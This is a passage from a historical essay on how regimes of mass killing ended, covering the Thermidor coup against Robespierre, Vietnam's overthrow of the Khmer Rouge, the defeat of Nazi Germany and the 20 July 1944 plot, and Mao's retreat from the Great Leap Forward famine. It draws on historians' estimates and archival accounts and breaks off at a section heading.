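Much of Jones's evidence also comes from the winners. They asked Parisian officials to report on what had happened, and nearly two hundred did. An official who had wavered, or had backed the Commune until ten o'clock, had good reason to claim that he had been loyal to the Convention all along. Biard warns that many of the sources were written later and are politically slanted. He also thinks that neither side mobilized very many men, that turnout was far below that of the rising of May and June 1793, and that the Commune's supporters mostly drifted home.

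Biard may be right about the numbers. Even in his version, the men outside the city hall decided the outcome, since they could have reversed the afternoon's vote if they had stayed and attacked. It is still unclear whether Parisians defeated Robespierre or merely declined to fight for him. Either way, the decree alone was not enough, and the older account is wrong mainly on this point.

Jones and Biard agree that nobody had spent weeks preparing a plot, which is compatible with Tallien's night of frantic visits and at least some of the bargaining that Durand de Maillane remembered. They also agree that the day was chaotic, and Jones thinks few gamblers would have backed the Convention that morning. The attempt nearly failed because the deputies went to dinner. Thermidor therefore shows that colleagues can remove a zealot, but it is poor evidence that they usually will.

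### How the Terror ended

The victors first repealed the law of 22 Prairial, which had threatened them. They did so unanimously and to loud applause on 1 August, five days after the arrests. In Archives parlementaires' *Décret rapportant la loi du 22 prairial* (1985), one speaker after another condemns the law or the jurors who applied it, but the deputies kept the Tribunal. Pierre-Louis Bentabole called the law's principles murderous, but he did not want to interrupt the work of a court that he said terrified conspirators.

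Dismantling the rest of the regime took about ten months. In late August the Convention confined the Committee of Public Safety mainly to war and foreign affairs. It closed the Jacobin Club in November and lifted price controls in December. Antoine Fouquier-Tinville, the Tribunal's prosecutor, was guillotined in May 1795, and the Convention abolished the Tribunal at the end of that month.

Men who had supported the Terror repealed the law to protect themselves. They then blamed everything on Robespierre, which probably did much to end the rest of the Terror, because anyone who defended an emergency measure now seemed to be defending him. Moderate deputies also came back from prison and changed the balance of votes. The process soon went further than some of the plotters wanted, and in 1795 the Convention deported two of them, Collot d'Herbois and Billaud-Varenne, to South America.

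The Jacobins' enemies also took revenge. In Paris, gangs of well-dressed young men known as muscadins attacked Jacobins in the streets. In the south, where the violence became known as the White Terror, crowds and armed bands massacred prisoners in 1795. Several hundred people died, compared with more than 40,000 in the Terror.

The deadliest violence of the period was in the west, where the army was fighting a rebellion, and Thermidor did not end it. The New York Review of Books puts the death toll there at possibly more than 200,000. The worst of the army's massacres had subsided by May 1794, when the government removed the general responsible for them. Thermidor did stop the rapid growth in political executions in Paris, and the review is probably right that a victory for the Commune would have meant many more. Robespierre had just promised further purges, and a failed attempt to arrest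 him would have given him many more opponents to purge.

### "Thermidor" as a stage of every revolution

The month's name has become a general term. Quillette's *Remembering 9 Thermidor, the End of the Terror* (2024) cites Merriam-Webster's definition of "Thermidor" as a moderate counter-revolutionary stage that follows an extremist one. On the left, the term is usually an accusation. Leon Trotsky, for example, called Stalin's rise the Soviet Thermidor because he thought Stalin had betrayed the revolution.

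The American historian Crane Brinton made the strongest claim for the term in *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938), which compares the English, American, French and Russian revolutions. He likened a revolution to a fever. In his account, moderates take power first, then extremists push them out and impose a reign of terror and virtue. Thermidor is the convalescence that follows, when people return to ordinary pleasures and their rulers ask less of them. He admitted that the American case fitted only in part. If he was right, zealous regimes tend to lose their zeal on their own, because hardly anyone can sustain it for long.

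Russia is a problem for Brinton's theory. He dated its Thermidor to 1921, when Lenin allowed private trade again, but the forced collectivisation of farming, the famine of 1932–33 and the Great Terror of 1937–38 all came later and killed millions of people. The regime had therefore not been halted in any useful sense. If these later events count as a relapse, the theory excludes very little, since any lull can be called convalescence and any later killing a relapse.

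It is not clear that exhaustion halted the regime, even in France. Robespierre was worn out and had been ill. But if Jones is even partly right about the crowds, many Parisians still cared enough about politics to spend half the night in the streets.

### Where Robespierre was vulnerable

Robespierre needed the Convention's votes. In June he had told the deputies, correctly, that the Committee of Public Safety was nothing without them. The majority that had let him destroy Danton could also turn against him. If he had been able to rule without the Convention, Tallien's interruption would have been brave but futile, and Tallien would have been dead within a day.

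Robespierre also had no troops of his own. For a few hours the Commune's men could probably have taken the Convention, but they were part-time soldiers, they respected the Convention, and nobody gave them a clear order. A few hundred paid guards who answered only to him might have been enough to reverse the arrests. Bad leadership was also part of the weakness, since a competent commander might have reversed them with the men already there.

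Robespierre's enemies could physically seize him. He lived in known lodgings, he came to the Convention that day as usual, and his influence depended on him in person, so a few ushers could remove him by leading him away. They had to capture him twice, because he was free again before the afternoon was over and Barras had to recapture him. The officers who plotted against Hitler in 1944 never managed to seize him.

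Finally, Robespierre frightened people who could still act together. Fear alone had not been enough on 12 June, when the deputies were also afraid but gave way. By late July the fear had spread to his own colleagues on the Committee, and after his speech almost any deputy could share it. The deputies still met in one hall, where each could hear how many others were shouting, and formal models of coups treat that kind of shared knowledge as crucial. If Robespierre had closed the Convention in June, the same men might have been just as frightened but had no safe way to find each other.

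Robespierre's speech also warned his targets well before he was ready to move against them. The New York Review of Books reports Jones's view that Robespierre was almost certainly planning another purge but did not intend it to happen immediately, because armed support from the sans-culottes could take weeks to organise.

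## Defeat from outside: the Khmer Rouge and Nazi Germany

Robespierre's colleagues brought him down in a day. Soldiers tried to overthrow Pol Pot, the leader of Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, in June 1978 but failed, and his government lost power only when Vietnam invaded and drove it out seven months later. Insiders also failed to overthrow Hitler, and his regime fell only when foreign armies overran Germany. These two cases are unusual, because foreign armies have ended few mass killings.

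### Cambodia from 1975 to 1979

The Khmer Rouge were communist rebels who captured Phnom Penh, the capital, on 17 April 1975. They emptied the cities and put the population to work on the land. According to Tufts University, they wanted an agrarian communist state and tried to control everything from farming to family life. They set out to eliminate Buddhism, the educated urban class, several ethnic minorities, and any members of the Khmer majority they judged unfit, by standards that kept widening. About 20,000 ethnic Vietnamese were still in the country when the Khmer Rouge took over. Only a very small number appear to have survived, according to *Treatment of the Vietnamese* by the ECCC, the tribunal that later tried the regime's leaders. Scheffer estimates in *Cambodia's Descent Into a Death Spiral* that the regime tortured and killed 20,000 captives from one prison, S-21 in Phnom Penh.

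Nobody counted the dead at the time, so Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, estimated the total by demographic accounting. He started with the population in 1975, added births, and subtracted emigrants and the people who would have died in ordinary times. The difference between this result and the number still alive in 1979 is the number of excess deaths. Most of the inputs are uncertain, partly because Cambodia's first full census after the regime was in 1998, so he used a range of plausible values. This gave 1.2 to 2.8 million excess deaths, with a median of 1.9 million, or 21 per cent of the population.

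Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010) reports that experts working for the tribunal estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths. Earlier estimates ranged from 741,000 to 3.3 million. The highest came from the government that replaced the Khmer Rouge, which collected reports of deaths from households across the country without checking whether several relatives had reported the same person. The tribunal's experts thought 800,000 to 1.3 million people died violently and the rest from hunger, overwork and other causes. Heuveline suggests that the regime may have killed more people by cutting food production and medical care than by any of its campaigns against particular groups.

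### Raids, purges and defectors

The Khmer Rouge and the Vietnamese communists had fought on the same side, but Pol Pot had long wanted to be free of Vietnam's influence. Nguyen and Asselin (2024) describe the break in *The Third Indochina War*. Khmer Rouge fighters attacked Vietnamese troops who were withdrawing from Cambodia in January 1973. The Khmer Rouge deliberately took Phnom Penh first, two weeks before Saigon fell, to show that they could win without Vietnamese help. The two new governments then quarrelled over their borders. These disputes could have been settled, and Vietnam even returned an island it had seized. But they escalated during a power struggle inside the Cambodian party in 1976 and 1977, which the faction most hostile to Vietnam won.

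On the night of 30 April 1977, the second anniversary of the fall of Saigon, Cambodian troops massacred people at Châu Đốc in southern Vietnam. In September they attacked Tây Ninh province. Vietnam at first kept the killings quiet. Officials confiscated the notes and photographs of a Hungarian journalist who had learned of the attacks, and returned them later. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *Expert Describes Khmer Rouge Leadership As Paranoid* reports the tribunal testimony of the historian Stephen Morris, who thought Vietnam still hoped to settle the conflict privately.

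On 25 December 1977 Vietnamese troops invaded eastern Cambodia, stopped 39 kilometres from Phnom Penh and soon withdrew. Vietnam meant this as a warning, but the Khmer Rouge broke off diplomatic relations and declared victory.

Pol Pot was also purging his own side. In 1978 the regime turned on the Eastern Zone, the region next to Vietnam, and began arresting its soldiers for execution. *Escaped Khmer Rouge Soldier Testifies on Joining Vietnamese-Backed Liberation Army* (Murgier, 2016) reports that one of them, Chhun Samorn, escaped and joined a Vietnamese-backed army. Other troops in the zone mutinied, but the regime had crushed them by June. Nguyen and Asselin say the mutiny's failure led Vietnam to decide to invade. The conflict with Vietnam made the killing worse before ending it. The historian Ben Kiernan, whom Tufts University cites, places the regime's most horrific slaughter in its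 last six months, in the areas bordering Vietnam.

On 3 December 1978 Cambodian opponents of the regime announced that they had formed a United Front for National Salvation. According to Keesing's Record of World Events (1979), several of its leaders had served the Khmer Rouge. Heng Samrin, the president, had been a political commissar in the army, and Hun Sen had commanded a unit. The front promised to abolish forced labour and compulsory marriage, and to be lenient with officials who sincerely repented, which gave the regime's own men a reason to change sides. The Khmer Rouge called it "a Vietnamese political organization with a Khmer name". That was partly fair, because the front depended on Vietnam's army, but the purges had given its members their own reasons to fight Pol Pot.

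Vietnam planned to invade on 4 January 1979, when the ground would be dry and the rice ready to harvest. The Khmer Rouge learned of the plan and struck first on 23 December, so Vietnam brought the date forward by ten days. Nguyen and Asselin put the invading force at up to 250,000 men, with 600 armoured vehicles and 137 aircraft. Western analysts at the time estimated about 100,000 Vietnamese and 20,000 fighters from the front.

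About half the Cambodian army, some 50,000 men, held two pieces of territory that jutted into Vietnam. The Vietnamese encircled these troops and bombed them heavily. On 7 January the invaders entered Phnom Penh almost without firing a shot, because the government and the garrison had already left.

### Why the weaker side kept attacking

Vietnam had six times Cambodia's population and, by the Khmer Rouge's own figures, ten times as many soldiers. It also had far more tanks, a stronger air force and better commanders. Historians have offered several explanations for why the Khmer Rouge provoked Vietnam anyway.

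One is that they overestimated their own strength. On 10 May 1978, Phnom Penh radio explained how Cambodia could win (BBC Summary of World Broadcasts, *Cambodia's Strategy of Defence against Vietnam*, 1978). The broadcast said each Cambodian soldier had to kill 30 Vietnamese, so two million troops would be more than enough to defeat Vietnam's 50 million people, with six million Cambodians left over. The announcer said the army had met this target so far, and called on listeners to "purify" the army, the party and the masses.

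Wartime radio exists to raise morale, so the arithmetic is weak evidence of what Pol Pot believed. The broadcast's description of the Vietnamese withdrawal in January 1978 as a rout, with 29,000 Vietnamese casualties, may be more revealing. If the leaders believed even part of this, they had mistaken Vietnam's warning for a victory and had good reason to go on raiding. The party was executing its own members, so officers would have been reluctant to correct the leaders.

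Morris blames the regime's political culture, which he considers paranoid and even more Maoist than China's. The Japan Times' *When paranoia is in power prepare to be surprised* (2000), a review of his book on the war, describes an earlier example. In July 1973 the Khmer Rouge attacked Phnom Penh while American aircraft were still defending it, and suffered enormous losses. The US Congress had already voted to cut off funding for the war after 15 August, so the rebels might well have taken the city if they had waited six weeks.

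At the tribunal, defence lawyers challenged Morris's view that the attacks on Vietnam were irrational. They said he had not studied the regime's own documents, and they cited another historian, William Duiker, who thought the regime's reaction was rational. They also produced instructions from 1975 for troops to ask intruders to leave before fighting them, and a telegram from a commander who was waiting for orders before he fought back. Morris agreed that these documents did not sound irrational, but replied that people who behave irrationally do not always do so. This is true, though it makes his theory harder to test. His stronger argument was that he could not see what interest a weak country served by attacking a strong one's villages.

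Others attribute the war to old enmity. The journalist Elizabeth Becker traces it to a divide between Cambodia's Indian-rooted culture and Vietnam's Chinese-rooted one. Verso Books' *Nationalism painted red* objects that she illustrates the divide with clothing, cooking and dance but never shows how it led to an invasion. Such an old divide also cannot explain why the fighting escalated in 1977. Hatred of Vietnam cannot explain why Khmer Rouge forces also raided across the opposite border into Thailand, which Morris described as having no aggressive intentions.

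Fear of being absorbed by Vietnam is a more convincing motive. Vietnamese communists had once planned an Indochinese federation under their leadership, and Nguyen and Asselin think they kept a "neocolonialist attitude" towards their smaller neighbours. In July 1977 Vietnam signed a treaty that strengthened its hold on Laos. Phnom Penh radio warned that if the Vietnamese conquered Cambodia, the Cambodian race would disappear within about 30 years. The fear was reasonable, but massacring Vietnamese villagers made an invasion more likely.

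Chinese support may have made Pol Pot bolder. China gave him a triumphant welcome in September 1977, and its personnel trained and armed his troops. But it did not control him, and a Wilson Center publication notes how little tangible benefit China got for its aid. In August 1978 the Chinese advised him to prepare for a long war, which suggests they did not expect to save his government. China did attack Vietnam, but not until six weeks after Phnom Penh fell.

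These explanations are compatible. Fear and ideology gave the Khmer Rouge a motive, while Chinese backing and an imaginary victory may have led them to think they could get away with it. The final attack, on 23 December 1978, needs no special explanation, because by then they knew an invasion was coming.

### Vietnam's reasons

Vietnam put up with Khmer Rouge rule for more than three years. In September 1977, soon after Cambodian troops massacred Vietnamese civilians, it congratulated Pol Pot's party when the party announced its existence. That month the Vietnamese leadership considered either helping friendly Cambodians take power or pushing Pol Pot into negotiating. It also asked China to mediate, without success. The failed mutiny of June 1978 removed the best chance of change from within.

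By then Vietnam's leaders also felt threatened by China. Chinese crews were building an air base in Cambodia from which military aircraft could reach Ho Chi Minh City in half an hour. In *Vietnam's strategic thinking during the Third Indochina War*, Path (2020) argues that the invasion was a rational response to this threat and to an economic crisis at home, and that Vietnam also hoped the invasion would cement its alliance with the Soviet Union. He rejects the idea that Vietnam wanted hegemony and thinks it sought a regional bloc that it would dominate. A reviewer for Asian Review of Books reasonably calls that a softer form of hegemony.

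Morris did not think humanitarian concern was among Vietnam's motives for invading. Goldhagen (2009), in *How Eliminationist Assaults End*, agrees and points out that Vietnam had its own prison camps. If the Khmer Rouge had kept their violence inside Cambodia and stayed on tolerable terms with Vietnam, the invasion would probably not have happened, however many Cambodians they killed.

### The regime fell but the movement survived

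A Vietnamese leader reportedly predicted that the world would forget the Cambodian problem in two weeks. China invaded northern Vietnam on 17 February 1979 and withdrew within a month, but Vietnam had to keep large forces on its border with China for years in case China invaded again.

At the United Nations, most governments treated the invasion as the main offence. In January 1979 thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for all foreign forces to leave Cambodia, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution. The United States said it took "great exception" to the Khmer Rouge's human rights record but could not accept one country overthrowing another's government. In 1980 the General Assembly voted 74 to 35 to let Pol Pot's delegation keep Cambodia's seat, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pol Pot's delegation seated again by UN* (1980). Two years later, after the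 Khmer Rouge had joined a coalition with two non-communist groups, an attempt to remove the delegation failed by 90 votes to 29. Echoes & Reflections' *Cambodian Genocide Overview* (2017) says the Khmer Rouge held the seat for twelve years, and Tufts University says until 1993.

With Chinese aid, the Khmer Rouge also fought a guerrilla war against the new government. Vietnamese troops stayed until 1989, largely at Soviet expense, and one Vietnamese official called the occupation "our version of Afghanistan". The Khmer Rouge continued to kill civilians. UCDP, a research programme that records armed conflicts, recorded 53 deaths from their attack on a train in August 1990. They took part in the 1991 peace settlement, then went back to fighting. They also kept purging their own ranks. In 1997 Pol Pot allegedly had his former defence minister murdered for planning to negotiate, and other Khmer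 Rouge then arrested Pol Pot. He died in April 1998, and the last political leaders surrendered that December.

The Khmer Rouge leaders do not seem to have changed their minds in nineteen years of defeat. But they had lost the state, and with it the power to move the whole population around, decide how much it ate and arrest anyone they chose. Losing that power was enough to end the mass killing, even though the leaders were still alive, armed and internationally recognised.

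### How Germany acquired its enemies

In the spring of 1941 the British Empire was the only great power still fighting Germany. The Soviet Union was supplying Germany with grain and oil, and the United States was sending arms to Britain but had not entered the war. Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June. On 11 December, four days after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, Germany declared war on the United States. Its treaty with Japan did not require this, because Japan had been the attacker.

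Hitler could have avoided war with the Soviet Union only by giving up much of what he wanted, because conquering land in the east was central to his programme. He had more choice about war with the United States. He declared it because he thought it was coming anyway, and because he wanted to encourage Japan and let his submarines attack American shipping. But Congress had until then declared war only on Japan, and Hitler's declaration meant that President Franklin Roosevelt didn't have to persuade it to fight Germany too.

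The three powers Hitler had brought together did not trust one another. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, had wanted to crush the Soviet state in its infancy. Stalin suspected the British and Americans of delaying a landing in France so that Germans and Russians would go on killing each other. The Western allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, partly to assure Stalin that they would not make a separate peace. The alliance broke up soon after the war, but none of its members could feel safe while Hitler ruled Germany. Goldhagen argues that they fought to destroy the regime because it was bent on conquering the continent, not because it was committing mass murder.

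### The plot of 20 July 1944

A group of German officers and civilians tried to remove Hitler before the Allies reached Germany. On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg carried a bomb in his briefcase into a meeting at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, and left before it went off. He had brought two explosive charges, but he was interrupted and had time to prime only one. The meeting was in a hut with open windows, which let much of the blast escape, and another officer had probably moved the briefcase behind a heavy table support. Four people died of their injuries, but Hitler was only slightly hurt.

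Stauffenberg flew to Berlin, convinced that Hitler was dead. The plotters there planned to use Operation Valkyrie, an official plan for putting down unrest, to make the army arrest Nazi leaders. They lost several hours waiting for reliable news and never got control of the radio or the telephone lines. German soldiers had sworn an oath to Hitler personally, and many would act against his government only if he was dead. Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion was sealing off the government district, went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who put him on the telephone to Hitler. Remer recognised the voice and turned his men against the coup. A firing squad shot Stauffenberg that night.

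Unlike Robespierre, Hitler faced no assembly that could vote for his arrest, so the plotters had to kill him first and win most of their support afterwards. They lost that support once people learned he was alive.

A successful coup might not have ended the killing at once either. The SS, which ran the camps, had its own troops and might have fought for control. One of the conspirators, Arthur Nebe, had commanded a killing squad in the Soviet Union.

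### How late the defeat came

By July 1944 the Nazis had killed most of the Jews who would die in the Holocaust. *Quantifying the Holocaust* (Stone, 2019) uses railway records to measure the pace of the killing in occupied Poland, and finds that the Nazis murdered more than 1.47 million Jews in about 100 days in 1942, over a quarter of all those they killed during the war. *A Mathematical Biologist Reconstructs the Grotesque Efficiency of the Nazis' Killing Machine* (Stix) dates this surge to August through October and reports that the campaign slowed only because so few Jews were left in occupied Poland. The Allies landed in France more than a year and a half after the surge. In the Białystok District, the occupiers had murdered about 210,000 Jews and 72,000 Poles by the time the Soviet army arrived in July 1944, according to *Before thalidomide*, a history of a Nazi-era medical researcher.

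The Nazi regime went on killing wherever it could still reach victims. In the spring and early summer of 1944, when it was clearly losing the war, it deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to their deaths at Auschwitz. In the last months of the war, guards marched prisoners away from the advancing armies and shot many who could not keep up. Goldhagen thinks a victorious Germany might never have stopped, because it planned to rule other peoples permanently by force, though nobody can test that. The deportations from Hungary show that the prospect of defeat did not stop the killing, and the Allies had to occupy the places where it was happening.

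### What the victors relied on

Both regimes were weaker than the enemies they fought. The Khmer Rouge would probably have survived if Vietnam had been no stronger than Cambodia. Germany was harder to defeat, and none of the three main Allies could be sure of beating it alone. It might have controlled most of Europe for many years if it had faced only Britain.

Provocation was just as important in Cambodia, because Vietnam had been willing to tolerate the Khmer Rouge. Pol Pot did not need to raid Vietnamese villages to remake Cambodian society, so a more cautious leader with the same ideals might have avoided the war. Hitler had less room for caution because he wanted land that belonged to other countries. He could have delayed some of his wars or fought his enemies one at a time, but he would have had to fight at least some of them.

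Neither regime could hide its preparations completely or win before its enemies responded. Vietnam knew where to find the Cambodian army and how to go round it. The Soviet Union failed to act on many warnings in 1941, but it had enough territory and people to survive the first attack and recover. Both regimes concealed much of what happened in their camps and prisons, but this gave them little protection because their enemies were mainly fighting over borders, territory and security.

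The people these regimes drove away helped the regimes' enemies, though probably not enough to decide either war. Defectors gave Vietnam a Cambodian government to install, but the Vietnamese army could have reached Phnom Penh without them. The purges probably did more damage by depriving the Khmer Rouge of loyal soldiers and officers just before the invasion. Some of the many scientists Germany drove out, including Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls, helped build the atomic bomb. The Allies first tested it in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. If the German army had held out until August, the Allies might have dropped the bomb on a German city.

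## The retreat from the Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong's government gave up the Great Leap Forward voluntarily, without a foreign army driving Mao from power or an assembly ordering his arrest. By then, famine had killed at least 15 million people. The government had begun to moderate the policy almost two years earlier, before most of those deaths, but then reversed course.

### Communes, quotas and imaginary harvests

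In November 1957 Mao announced that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. Most Chinese people were peasants, so farming had to supply the workers, the food and much of the money for new industry. According to *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001), the leaders thought this was possible because they expected very large collective farms to grow far more grain.

In 1958 officials merged village cooperatives into about 26,500 people's communes, each with thousands of households, and opened communal kitchens that served free meals. The government recruited 16.4 million villagers to work in the cities, and set many others to digging irrigation works or making iron in backyard furnaces. The state was the only legal buyer of grain, and each province had a quota to deliver. The government based quotas on past yields until 1957, but from 1958 it used the harvest that officials predicted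 for the coming year.

Officials had good reason to predict a large harvest. Mao had made Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, a senior economic planner, confess to excessive caution, and the cautious party leader of Henan province had lost his job. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how officials then competed to claim higher yields. In June 1958 village officials in Henan claimed a record wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, when a good modern field yields about ten. Shandong province reported four times its true harvest for the year. Even Jilin, which exaggerated least of the 22 provinces in the study, overstated its harvest by 13 per cent.

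The leaders knew that some of this was exaggerated but did not discount it nearly enough. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that the national harvest, after allowing for false reports, was about 425 million tonnes, and 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the supposed surplus, and Mao proposed planting less grain. The area planted with grain fell by 13 per cent between 1957 and 1959.

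The harvest then collapsed while China went on exporting grain. In the table below, the output figures follow An and colleagues, and the exports and deaths follow Fan and colleagues:

| Year | Grain output (million tonnes) | Net grain exports (million tonnes) | Excess deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 200 | 2.9 | about 1 |
| 1959 | 170 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 143 | 2.7 | 10.1 |

Adding another 2.1 million deaths in 1961 brings this method's total to about 17 million, near the bottom of the range. *Resistance is Futile?* (Gooch 2018) reports an official Chinese figure of 15 million and academic estimates of 30 million and 32.5 million. The World Peace Foundation gives 36 million, and the publisher's summary of Teiwes and Sun's *China's Road to Disaster* gives 30 to 45 million.

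The estimates differ partly because some cover 1959 to 1961 and others cover 1958 to 1962. Official records also missed many deaths, so researchers who correct them with later censuses or local histories get higher totals. The estimates also depend on how many people would have died anyway. China had roughly 650 million people, so lowering the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand adds about two million excess deaths over three years.

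The Chinese government blamed the harvest failures mainly on the weather. An and colleagues tested that explanation with data from 25 provinces between 1954 and 1977. They estimated how much grain each province should have produced from its labour, land, animals, machines and fertiliser, and allowed for weather, peasants' nutrition, communal dining and the size of the collectives. In their 2001 draft, excessive grain collection explained 52 per cent of the fall in output, the transfer of labour and other resources to industry explained 29 per cent, and bad weather explained only 16 per cent. The published version, *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang 2005), attributed 61 per cent to the two policies together, down from about 80 per cent in the draft. The exact share evidently depends on the method, but both versions attribute most of the collapse to the two policies.

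Grain collection did so much damage because peasants lived through the winter and spring on what the state had left them. In some villages near Beijing, people who survived the first shortage were too weak to plant or harvest the next crop. An and colleagues built a model of this process, in which planners expect collective farms to raise productivity by 40 per cent, but it falls by 5 per cent. Even if the planners discover their mistake after one harvest and reverse the policy at once, the next harvest is worse. China's leaders delayed, and in the model another year's delay makes the collapse deeper and longer.

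### How Lushan ended the first retreat

Mao had begun to correct the policy himself. Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) reports that in late autumn 1958 Mao strongly condemned the practice of working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had already led to epidemics, starvation and deaths. He also recognised that campaigns against "rightists" were a major cause, because they had made officials put production before people's lives.

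Teiwes, in *Still Pursuing the Historical Mao*, describes the months that followed as a cooling-off phase, which Mao started and directed. Mao favoured moderate provincial leaders but did not restrain radical ones, such as the new leader of Henan, and he would not question the Leap itself.

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, recalled in Time's *No Dissent* that he had expected the meeting to amend the radical policies. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, then wrote Mao a private letter that criticised the Leap and the false harvest reports, though it did not mention famine. Mao took the letter as a personal attack, circulated it among the leaders and stripped Peng of his posts.

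In his reply to his critics, in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao insisted that the masses still supported the party. He was reassured by evidence such as a long talk with the party secretary of a commune in Suiping county, Henan, who told him that 3,000 people a day visited the commune. Suiping was in Xinyang prefecture, where at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960.

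In September Peng recanted in a letter, which appears in Mao's *Selected Works*. He thanked Mao for his patience and admitted "the extreme danger of my mistakes".

Before Lushan, an official who reported a poor harvest could say that he was following Mao's own advice, but afterwards the same report made him sound like Peng. Mao launched an extremely harsh campaign against "rightists", which brought back the pressure he had blamed for the deaths of 1958. Peng was a marshal and a member of the Politburo, the party's top committee, and he had written in private. A county official who sent a blunter message could expect worse treatment, so Peng's punishment silenced thousands of other officials.

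*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) also links provincial leaders' excessive grain collection to their hopes of promotion. Officials kept reporting good harvests, and in the 1959–60 season the state took nearly two-fifths of a crop that had shrunk by 15 per cent. In Guangshan, another county in Henan, officials reported a harvest of 239,000 tonnes when the real one was 88,000, and set a levy of 75,500 tonnes. When they could collect only 62,500, they began a brutal campaign to find the grain they thought peasants were hiding.

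The CIA's *The Chinese Communist Leadership, 1958-1961* dates new offensives to early 1960. The government kept moving villagers into industry, and the harvest fell by another 16 per cent. *Stalin's and Mao's Famines* compares Mao's retreat of 1959 with Stalin's retreat of 1930, which Stalin ended with a new assault in 1931 because he thought he had already beaten the peasants. Each leader could cancel a retreat as easily as he had ordered it, and in both countries the worst of the famine came after the retreat ended.

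### What Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues think ignorance explains much of the delay in 1959 and 1960. They inferred what Mao knew from what different officials did with grain. The central government decided how much each province had to send away. From 1958 provincial officials could decide, without telling Beijing, how much grain to sell back to villages short of food. If both levels of government knew about the famine and wanted to relieve it, the centre should have taken less from the hungriest provinces, and officials there should have sold more back.

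A study of provinces from 1954 to 1966 measured the famine by the fall in output, the excess death rate, the number of survivors born in each year, and child deaths reported in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women. Provincial officials were selling more grain back to the worst-hit areas by 1959 at the latest, but the central government did not take less grain from those provinces until 1961. In 1959 it took more from provinces whose harvests had fallen further. Yet it had reduced the amount of grain it demanded when floods ruined harvests in 1954 and 1956, so the system could respond to a shortage that the central government knew about.

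This is good evidence that the two levels of government behaved differently. To conclude from it that the centre was ignorant, we must also assume that the centre would have helped if it had known. Fan and colleagues argue that it would have, since the party depended on peasant support and Mao knew that famines had brought down dynasties. Their best evidence is the cut in planting, because leaders who knew that food was short would hardly have told farmers to grow less. But Mao proposed the cut in 1958, so it explains the first year of famine better than the second.

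Other evidence suggests that Mao knew a good deal and did not look into it further. He had discussed starvation in 1958. In August 1959, just after Lushan, the government reduced its official figure for the previous year's harvest from 375 million tonnes to 250 million, so it knew that officials had exaggerated by half. Some reports of shortage also reached Beijing that year. The central government told local officials to find their own solutions, and a few months later accepted their assurances that they had. Some historians quote Mao as saying in 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill, though others think he was talking about cancelling industrial projects.

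Better figures existed. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them later. Mao was therefore partly to blame for his own ignorance, because he had made it dangerous to tell him the truth.

### The second retreat

By 1960 the shortage had reached people whom the government could not neglect. Late that spring Zhou Enlai asked Anhui, one of the worst-hit provinces, to send grain to Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and the sites of the nuclear programme. According to Paltemaa's *Great Leap famine, 1958-62 (Urban Perspective)*, the government cut urban rations in July and September, and in August it ordered cities to reduce their workforces and send people back to farming. The central grain reserves did not grow after the autumn harvest, and Paltemaa thinks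 only this persuaded the leaders to treat the famine as an emergency. In Tianjin the authorities diagnosed about a quarter of the population with oedema, a swelling that often accompanies starvation.

Mao learned about the deaths in Xinyang on 24 October. In early November the leadership issued an emergency directive that again allowed villagers private plots and some local trade. Mao sent colleagues to investigate the provinces, and he asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. In his January 1961 *Speech At The Ninth Plenum Of The Eighth CPC Central Committee*, Mao called on the whole party to return to "investigation and study". Liu Shaoqi, Mao's deputy, spent weeks in his home province of Hunan that year and discovered how bad the famine was.

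The government then reversed the main policies of the Leap:

- **Grain imports.** The first foreign grain reached Tianjin in February 1961. Imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961, and about 80 per cent of the foreign grain went to the cities. This eventually allowed the state to take less from the villages.
- **Smaller farming units.** In 1958 the average unit that kept its own accounts had 2,675 households. By 1962 it had 41, so peasants could again see some connection between their work and their food.
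- **Fewer people in the cities.** The urban population had grown by 16.5 million by 1959, according to *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016), and it grew further in 1960. The government sent tens of millions of people back to the countryside, where they could grow food and no longer had a claim on city rations.

Fan and colleagues estimate that excess deaths fell by about four-fifths in 1961, even though villages had less grain per head than in any other year of the famine. Deaths may have fallen partly because the weakest people had already died. But relief probably saved many lives, and the government could have provided some of it earlier. It exported about 6.9 million tonnes of grain in 1959 and 1960, equal to the amount 38 million villagers would have kept in a year at the 1960 rate per head.

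In January 1962 more than 7,000 officials met in Beijing at the Seven Thousand Cadres Conference to discuss what had gone wrong. In *Talk At An Enlarged Working Conference Convened By The Central Committee*, Mao (1962) accepted the main responsibility for the centre's mistakes. He also told the officials, "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below". He complained that many districts had never heard about the self-criticism he had made at a meeting the previous June. Officials had apparently thought it safer to suppress it.

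The conference did not clear Peng Dehuai. *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone, 1990) translates a passage about him that party editors later cut from Liu's speech. In it, Liu admitted that many of the facts in Peng's letter were correct, but he defended the purge because, he said, Peng had led a secret clique with foreign connections. He said that others who had made the same criticisms had been entitled to do so. Schoenhals and Stone note that later research casts doubt on the charges. Liu's distinction gave later critics little protection, because they could not know in advance whether Mao would see a letter as advice or as a plot.

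### Did his colleagues push Mao aside?

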